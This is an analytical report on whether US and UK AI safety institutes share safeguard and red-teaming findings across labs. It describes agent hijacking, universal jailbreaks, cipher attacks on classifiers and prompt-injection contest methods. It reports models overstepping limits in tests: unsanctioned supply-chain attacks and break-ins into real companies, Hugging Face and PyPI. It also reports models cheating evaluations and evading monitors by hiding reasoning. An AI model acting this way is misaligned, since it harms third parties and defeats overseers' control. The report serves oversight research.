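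The team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because OpenAI's other protections would block them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a known type of attack that makes an AI agent act against its user, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws unexploitable, but OpenAI's post says CAISI had thought so.

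According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the attacks immediately and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI didn't give either date. CAISI was attacking the released product, so the public was very probably using the flawed version until the fix. The public learned of the flaws on 12 September, about eight weeks after the launch.

The two software flaws were in OpenAI's product, so a description of them would have been of little use to a rival. Any lab building agents could have used the more general lesson that a seemingly harmless flaw can become dangerous once an attacker has hijacked the agent. CAISI could have shared that lesson without revealing anything about OpenAI's code, and once the flaws were fixed, a warning would have put OpenAI's users at little risk.

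OpenAI's post does not mention CAISI sharing the findings with another lab. But OpenAI might never have found out if it had, so the omission is only weak evidence that CAISI didn't. The same is true of any company's account of the feedback it received.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration that wasn't tied to one launch. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful questions.

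OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the monitor, a separate model that checks conversations for dangerous content, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, and OpenAI noted that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them.

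UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, it changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or further trained its classifiers (the smaller models that flag harmful content). The testers also found faults in the product's settings that let harmful material through unchecked, and OpenAI corrected them. OpenAI did not say how long any of these fixes took.

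Part of this was public two months before the September post. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, reported that government testers found seven universal attacks over four rounds and that OpenAI patched all seven. Both institutes had early access to prototypes. It is unclear from the card how much of the work CAISI did, but OpenAI credits UK AISI with thorough investigations that helped it improve its safeguards efficiently.

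The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, but the seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. A flaw can therefore carry over from one system to another, at least when the same company built both and their defences are similar. The card has no results for competitors' models, so it is unclear whether these attacks would have worked on Claude or Gemini.

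By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institute did not repeat that assessment in its own short note on the collaboration.

Neither the post nor the system card mentions another lab hearing about these attacks before publication. Some would have been awkward to share, because explaining a weakness that the testers found using the monitor's private reasoning could also have revealed to a rival how OpenAI's monitor works.

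### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's equivalent defence is called Constitutional Classifiers, a set of models that screen conversations with Claude for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions, which they tested on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They kept finding weaknesses after release. At critical moments the company and the testers were in touch every day.

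Some of the findings would have been much more useful to rivals than others. Some attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers and similar tricks, an old idea that other companies' filters might also miss. Others were tailored to Anthropic's defences, and a competitor would have learned more from them about Anthropic than about its own model. The testers also found that certain hidden instructions could get past the classifiers entirely, a flaw Anthropic said it had patched.

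Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the testers built a universal jailbreak that its standard detection methods missed. It did this to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack. CyberScoop attributed the change to the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic called the jailbreak sophisticated in its post, but gave the underlying class of weakness as its reason. If the weakness came from a general feature of classifiers, other labs that use them would have wanted to know.

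The testers had also recently used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so the repair was apparently unfinished when the company disclosed the jailbreak. The disclosure was safe because it was too general for an attacker to use. An institute could send other labs an equally general notice, though they might find it hard to act on.

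Anthropic did not say how quickly it fixed anything. It credited most discoveries to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to improve it), so outsiders can't tell which institute found what. Like OpenAI's, its public account gives no sign that another lab heard about the findings before they were published.

The company gave the testers inside information, including the design of its safeguards, live classifier scores, and a record of known vulnerabilities. The institutes therefore know of weaknesses they did not discover themselves, and the law would make those the hardest to pass on.

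### Who controlled the public account?

The two companies published descriptions of the flaws, and the institutes referred readers to them. On 13 September 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that it was pleased the companies had shared their insights, and directed readers to their websites. NIST did the same on 25 September. Both companies had posted on the same day, one day before the AI Security Institute, so the parties had probably agreed on the timing. Neither the companies nor the institutes disclosed whether the institutes approved the wording or could have published the findings without the companies' consent.

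The companies had a good security reason to be vague. In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI left out the details of some attacks that other outside testers had found, to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". But the companies also benefited from choosing which findings to mention. If an institute reported a flaw that a company thought too minor or too expensive to fix, readers could not count on learning of it from the September posts.

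The posts did give competitors some general lessons. Anthropic encouraged more developers to work with the institutes and "share their own lessons more widely", and OpenAI wrote that such work helps governments develop best practices for the whole industry. Both companies seem comfortable with lessons spreading through their own posts or government guidance, but that is not the same as agreeing that an official may describe an unreleased model's weakness to a rival.

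UK AISI does publish some results under its own name, including its joint tests with the American institute in 2024 and, in November 2025, its findings from tests of whether several Claude models would act against their users' or developers' intentions. The developer may still report results first, as OpenAI did on 23 April 2026 with UK AISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.5. UK AISI published its own evaluation in the following two weeks.

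### Feedback in 2026

That April report, the system card for GPT-5.5, contains the clearest later example of feedback on safeguards. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that drew harmful answers to every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but it acknowledged that UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because of a fault in the version OpenAI provided.

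OpenAI launched the model anyway, which it was free to do. It reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified, but this doesn't show whether the jailbreak UK AISI found still worked. The card does not mention anyone warning other labs about that jailbreak, and doesn't describe it in enough detail for them to test for it.

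OpenAI also received results on what GPT-5.5 could do. Given five attempts at each of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the model solved about 90%, compared with about 71% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error were wide. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.4 had never completed the attack.

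CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release and found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security over a helpful-only GPT-5. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's automated hacking tests, but CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tested it by hand. The public learned of these conclusions from OpenAI's summary, about six weeks before the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own reports.

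Companies continued to relay CAISI's opinions after that instruction, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 before Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, and none found a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to the June export controls.

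The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this praise, and no published CAISI report accompanied it. The post does not mention any weaknesses that CAISI may have reported to the company.

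Anthropic also checked competitors' models itself and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. It argued from this that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. Anthropic did not say in its post whether it had told the other developers before publishing. If the abilities were as routine as Anthropic argued, there was not much to warn them about. The check does show that a lab can test a rival's public model in this way without help from an institute.

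In the same post, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. American officials should therefore learn more about Anthropic's weaknesses than their own testers find. Anthropic did not say whether the officials may pass this information to other labs.

UK AISI could give no feedback on Mythos 5.1 before its launch, when feedback is most useful. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still uncover problems, but only after the company has decided which safeguards to launch with.

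### Do testers carry knowledge from one lab to the next?

In the summer of 2025, CAISI and UK AISI were both giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. At UK AISI, the same team gave feedback to both labs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's attacks on safeguards, Davies said the team had worked with most of the leading labs over two years, and gave ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers as examples. UK AISI restricts information to named staff, but the groups working on these projects were evidently not wholly separate.

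Testers begin with attacks that have worked before. Davies described one model that the team broke in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, and another, released six months later, that took more than seven hours to break. Because the first attack was public, reusing it did not breach any company's confidence. The example shows that the team reuses what it knows, but it isn't evidence that this includes what a lab told it or let it learn in private.

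The September posts contain a more suggestive parallel. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had found some of its universal jailbreaks with automated techniques, and Anthropic wrote that government testers had built automated systems to improve attacks on its classifiers. The testers may have developed a method on one company's model and then used it on the other's. But Anthropic doesn't identify which institute built the systems it describes, neither company dated the findings, and many researchers automate such attacks.

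AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, provides better evidence. It reported that a single technique had defeated safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also said that the institute had shared the results with both companies before publication and that both had responded with new defences. The wording doesn't make clear whether each company saw the other's results in advance or only its own, though either would have been enough for it to start on a fix.

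Testers who try an attack from one lab's model on another's could give the second lab much of the benefit of a cross-lab warning while telling it only about its own model. This helps only labs whose models the institute is testing, and only when the testers have time to try the attack again. They may also miss a weakness in the second model because they know its defences less well. The public record doesn't show how often testers reuse attacks in this way, or whether any agreement stops them.

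Feedback sometimes includes a little about competitors. In its results in the GPT-5.5 system card, UK AISI compares the model with others it had tested and reports that the best result on a simulated company network was three successes in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had one. The better model was probably Claude Mythos Preview, because UK AISI called GPT-5.5 the second model to complete one of its simulations and had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview earlier in April. If so, what OpenAI learned about its competitor may already have been on the institute's website.

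In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI directly that one of OpenAI's models and models from another, unnamed lab had gone beyond the limits of a cyber test, according to OpenAI (2026). The public learned of it the next day.

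## What findings have reached other labs?

A lab can act on a finding about a competitor's model if it can reproduce the problem on its own, and it benefits most if it learns of the problem before attackers do. Much of what the two institutes have published is hard for other labs to reproduce, because the institutes usually leave out the attacks that worked. Labs have received more usable material from public competitions that the institutes helped run. In one competition, the sponsoring companies appear to have received attacks that had worked against their rivals' models.

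### Anonymised results

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It tested five models that were already available to the public and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, without naming the companies that had released them.

The testers asked the models more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written privately, and most of the models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking puzzles meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of a set of short software tasks, and no model completed any of the long ones.

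The testers also attacked the safeguards of every model except Yellow. When they asked harmful questions directly, most of the models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of the questions in the institute's private set. They then built one simple attack for each model, which either put the question into a prompt template or reworded it in a few steps. When they tried the attack five times on each question, all four models complied at least once with almost every question.

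UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. A developer that recognised its model's colour in the post could also compare it with the others, but the post included no prompts to try. The testers tailored a separate attack to each model, so the results don't show that any single attack worked on two of them. Another lab reading about Green's weakness would have learned only that competitors' models had weaknesses too.

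UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of research, and the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, not compare particular models or developers, so it labelled systems "Model A" or "Provider 1".

In the best-known result, which Davies also described, attackers seeking harmful biological answers took ten minutes to break one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, to break another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as an improvement "between model generations". The institute's own text does not specify whether the same company built both models, so the comparison may reflect one company's progress or a difference between two companies.

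Other comparisons in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggest that safeguards improved unevenly. For the same kind of biological request, one recent model's safeguards took 30 minutes to break, while those of a recent model from another company took roughly ten times as long. One model's safeguards took five hours to break for biological requests but only ten minutes for another type of harmful request. An open model's safeguards took 20 minutes to break.

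These figures could embarrass a lab into spending more on safeguards, since it probably knows from its private feedback how its own model did, but the lab cannot use them to repair a filter. UK AISI thought that strong safeguards came mostly from the effort a company put in, and it found little sign that more capable models were harder to attack.

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI also warned that an attacker might talk to the main model in a language or code that a company's classifiers don't understand. Any company that uses classifiers can test for this problem immediately. Three months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that government testers had used ciphers against its classifiers, so the warning may have come partly from that work. The warning resembles the general message in the legal example above.

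### Named results

UK AISI often names the model when it publishes results on dangerous abilities, although labs probably guard these findings most closely. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had not deliberately planted a route into the network.

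The result doesn't give other labs anything to fix in their own models. It also doesn't show how those models would perform, though UK AISI expects to test other labs' models in future. Results like these are more useful to people who defend networks.

Another UK AISI study found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, developers of open models have roughly half a year to prepare after testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a leading closed model.

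Reports that name a model and describe its behaviour are more useful to other labs. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch when its only task was to complete a hacking evaluation (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario.

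GPT-6 Astra carried out full attacks on simulated outside software projects in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote malicious code for a project, then invented people to submit it for review. It often asked for permission first, and an automated message told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

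The testers also tried a partial remedy. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, they told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Another lab could copy that instruction the same day, and could check whether its own test software sends vague automatic replies. It would still have to run the simulations to learn whether its models behave the same way, because the reported comparison covers only OpenAI's models. Constantin also noted the institute's main caveat, that the model may have acted differently because it realised it was in a simulation.

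In October UK AISI published evidence that a similar problem affects several companies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why an Anthropic model attacked real people during one of the institute's tests, an incident covered in the next section. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which gave every lab a reason to check its own.

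UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) goes furthest in combining what testers learned from several labs before release. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

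UK AISI's results cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Newer models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at leaving things out of it when told to. In a simulated test, some also escaped their restrictions more often without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reported that their newest models were harder to monitor. UK AISI could add that the pattern held across competing labs, which no lab could establish by testing only its own unreleased models.

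凤凰网 also reported that the newest model in the study appears only under the code name DERWENT, and that the institute did not disclose who made it. The model may still have been unreleased, or its developer may have asked for anonymity. Competitors learned that an unidentified model shared the weakness, but they could not be sure whether it belonged to one of the three named companies or to another lab.

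A lab that relies on monitoring can repeat these measurements on its own models. The problem will probably be much harder to fix than a jailbreak, because the cause may lie in how the lab trains its models rather than in a filter it can update.

CAISI has published fewer named results. Before the administration told it to stop in June 2026, its best-known evaluation of a single developer was of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attackers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away a user's login details.

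DeepSeek was the lab that could use these results, which it could read when everyone else did. It has no announced agreement with CAISI. An American lab would have learned from the results that its models compared well, but not how to make them safer. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 measured hacking ability, so it was also of little help to an American lab looking for flaws.

### Shared tools and methods

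UK AISI has given other labs more testing tools than CAISI has. It made its Inspect software public in 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. It also lists ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control, and SandboxEscapeBench, which safely measures whether an agent can break out of its sealed environment. In June 2026 it released an engineering playbook that makes public parts of the research software behind its evaluations.

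SandboxEscapeBench is probably the most useful of these to a lab worried about a specific problem. If testers saw one company's agent break out of its sealed environment, they could add a similar escape route to the public test. Each lab could then check whether its own model takes that route, and the testers would not have to describe the original agent to its competitors. There is no public evidence that UK AISI has used its tools to pass on a finding this way, but if it had, outsiders would see only a new test.

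However, the institute keeps many of its most sensitive tests to itself. In 2024 it used private sets of chemistry and biology questions and harmful requests, along with ten hacking puzzles that it wrote itself so that the answers could not be in a model's training data. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A lab with Inspect can therefore run tests much as UK AISI does, but it doesn't have the questions and attacks that produced the institute's most worrying results.

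Some shared methods deal with mistakes in testing. In December 2025 CAISI published a write-up on how models can cheat in tests of AI agents, according to NIST. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Other labs could use these reports to recheck their own scores. The finding that models cheat in tests is one of the few that apply to almost any developer without describing anyone's safeguards.

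CAISI has also worked on testing agents against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. It published its first post on this about a year before it wrote about the competition. CAISI stressed that attackers keep inventing new techniques and adapting them to particular targets, so a fixed test soon becomes too easy. This advice would help a lab build a better test, but the lab would have to find the successful attacks itself.

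UK AISI has been fairly open about the security of its own tests. After its agents acted against real people, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described these changes in October "in the hope that it is helpful for others doing similar work". The institute had little reason to withhold them other than embarrassment, because no company's secrets were at stake.

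Lessons from inside companies are harder to publish. In July 2026, UK AISI posted "early learnings" from attacking several frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which outsiders normally can't test. The post suggests that the institute turns confidential work at more than one lab into general advice.

### Competitions that test several labs at once

The institutes have also helped Gray Swan, an AI security company, run contests in which members of the public attack many companies' models for prize money. Gray Swan (2025) described UK AISI as the main sponsor and judging partner of a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI helped set up the automated judging, and its staff decided appeals. The American institute was a co-judge, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors.

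Participants attacked AI agents whose makers they could not identify. The agents had simulated tools and written rules. One, for instance, was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records and had to keep each patient's details from the others. Some of the models had not yet been released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reported that attackers got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

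*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, held in the last quarter of 2025, that covered only hidden attacks. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without the agent's final answer revealing it. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and CAISI helped plan the analysis.

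The figures below come from Gray Swan, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and Dziemian and colleagues. The success rates are not directly comparable because the rules differed.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
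| Success rate, strongest to weakest model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attack data that labs received | the full dataset, for co-sponsors | attacks on a lab's own models and on open models |

Both contests provide much better evidence than the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that different labs' models share flaws, because the organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. In the later contest, they reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

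In one family of attacks, contest participants told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks succeeded on nine models in 21 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggested that such attacks exploit something common in how companies train models to follow instructions. They also noted that participants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make the models look more alike than they are. Participants also saw the whole conversation before writing their instructions, which real attackers usually could not do.

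When a tester breaks a well-defended model with hidden instructions, competitors' models very probably have a similar weakness. A warning would help competitors most if it included the attack itself, and the two contests handled this differently.

After the spring contest, Gray Swan wrote that the co-sponsoring labs would get "the full attack dataset" to build tests for their next models. This implies that OpenAI received attacks that had broken Claude, and Anthropic received attacks that had broken GPT-4o. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous in the published results at the request of their labs, so the data may not have shown whose model every attack had broken, but a lab could still try the prompts on its own model. This is the clearest case on record of detailed findings about one lab's models reaching its competitors, although the findings came from volunteers and the data from a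 private company.

Sharing was narrower after the later contest. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The institutes therefore have the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, which are the most likely to work on other models, but OpenAI may not have them. It might have received some if its share included attacks rerun on its own models. A lab can also ask for an evaluation on the full set of selected attacks, which would presumably show how badly its model does without giving it the attacks.

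Attacks on open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, went to the participating American labs. These three developers are not among the partners that Dziemian and colleagues list, so their rivals may have learned more about the models' flaws than they did. The organisers published only 95 attacks on a Qwen model, chosen because none of them worked on any closed model.

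CAISI wrote that it would use the data to improve its own security measurements and to advise on future contests. It did not mention passing attacks to labs.

The contests avoid several problems that a private warning would raise. The companies agreed to take part, the attackers were members of the public, and Gray Swan could hand out the data without an American official disclosing anything. But the late 2025 contest dealt only with hijacked agents. Inviting the public to get biological weapons instructions out of a model, then giving the successful prompts to several companies, would be much riskier.

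They are also fairly slow, since the paper on the late 2025 contest appeared in March 2026, although labs may have received their data sooner. The organisers have since run the contest more often, in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer sponsoring a separate contest on the same kind of attack. The report credits both institutes and several labs, now including Google DeepMind, with helping to build the contest. It does not specify what CAISI contributed to the later rounds, some of which took place after the order to stop publishing.

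### Has an official privately warned a rival?

No publication described in this section records an official privately telling one lab about a flaw in a named competitor's model. Two cases come close. UK AISI shared the boundary point jailbreaking work with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and its August message to OpenAI also mentioned models from another, unnamed lab.

The August message technically counts as a cross-lab warning, because OpenAI learned something about another developer's models. But OpenAI needed to act only on the information about its own model. The next section covers the incident behind the message.

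Officials could easily have warned labs privately without leaving any record, for example by phoning an engineer. A company that received a warning would have little reason to announce that it had shared a competitor's weakness, and might not want to lose a useful source. British ministers don't confirm which models the institute has tested, and CAISI no longer publishes reports that might mention a warning.

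A warning might also be hard to recognize. If testers reused an attack from one lab's model on another's, the second company's account would look like any other acknowledgment of outside testers.

The lack of a documented case is therefore almost no evidence against an occasional warning. It is slightly stronger evidence against a regular practice, which would be harder to keep quiet because it would involve many people at several companies and in two governments. Even so, the companies might all prefer silence if they all benefited.

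Members of Parliament or Congress could learn more by asking a narrower question than they have so far. They could ask an institute whether it has ever told one developer about a finding on another's model, and how many times. The institute could answer without naming a company or describing a flaw.

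## Who warned whom when AI models broke into real systems in 2026?

UK AISI's August message to OpenAI came during a run of accidental break-ins. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and projects. The companies published enough dates to show fairly well how news of the incidents spread.

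The published accounts record one dated notice from UK AISI to a lab and none from CAISI. The labs mostly learned of the problem from a rival's public disclosure, a private testing company or a search of their own records.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI (2026) was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and its only opening was a program that fetched software packages from outside. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, broke into its servers, and took test solutions from its production database.

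Hugging Face's security staff had begun containing the damage before OpenAI's staff contacted them. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who lists such incidents on his blog, the attack lasted five days and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models on 21 July. Between 16 and 21 July, other labs could read that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but they probably had little reason to suspect that the attack came from a lab's own test.

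This was an internal OpenAI test, so neither institute was likely to know about it unless OpenAI told them. OpenAI itself had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the August technical report that disclosed this, OpenAI (2026) promised to centralise its response to incidents.

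Part of the finding reached other companies through an ordinary software update. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package program. In its release notes for a new version, JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities. Any lab that used the same program to isolate its tests could install the update without knowing much about OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic searches its own records

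Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It told the testing company involved, Irregular, and the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

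All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find hidden text. Irregular, which several labs hire to test models' hacking abilities, supplied the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed. As a result, Claude found real systems when it searched for its fictional targets.

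In one exercise, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Early in its written reasoning, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it later took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, about an hour after the upload. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

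Anthropic published all this on 30 July and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. This is probably the clearest case of one lab warning the others about a fault they might share. The warning was public, but it didn't help attackers much because it mainly concerned a badly set up test. It was also specific enough for any lab to search its own records the same day.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, but its later findings only partly supported that explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped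 only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

A lab that relied on the July post would have checked its network settings. The September post gave it a reason to test its models' behaviour as well. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis. An institute sending an early warning would face the same problem, because finding the cause of a failure may take weeks.

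The first review had also missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Irregular tells its other customers

Irregular had tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as Anthropic. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. This model's instructions had also wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

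Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same test environment. This would have been a cross-lab warning if it had come from an institute. OpenAI did not disclose when it was told or in how much detail. Irregular may have shared something that wasn't yet public. Anthropic's account was public by 30 July, but Meta and Google had not yet confirmed anything when OpenAI mentioned the other labs on 4 August.

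Meta's case came out through the press. Mann reported for The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems, according to people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed a break-in on 5 August and said that Irregular had notified it (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). Irregular called the problem "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Neither Meta nor Irregular gave the date of the notice, so it is unclear whether Meta heard from Irregular before or after Anthropic published its post.

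Google waited longest, confirming on 18 September a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. According to Willison's extracts from the Journal's story, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google said Gemini stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

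Google had known about the break-ins since July. It told the Journal that they didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. The Journal's story, as Willison quotes it, doesn't cover how Google found out. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the faulty connection before Anthropic's own review, so Irregular most likely told Google in the last days of July, though Google could have found the break-ins itself.

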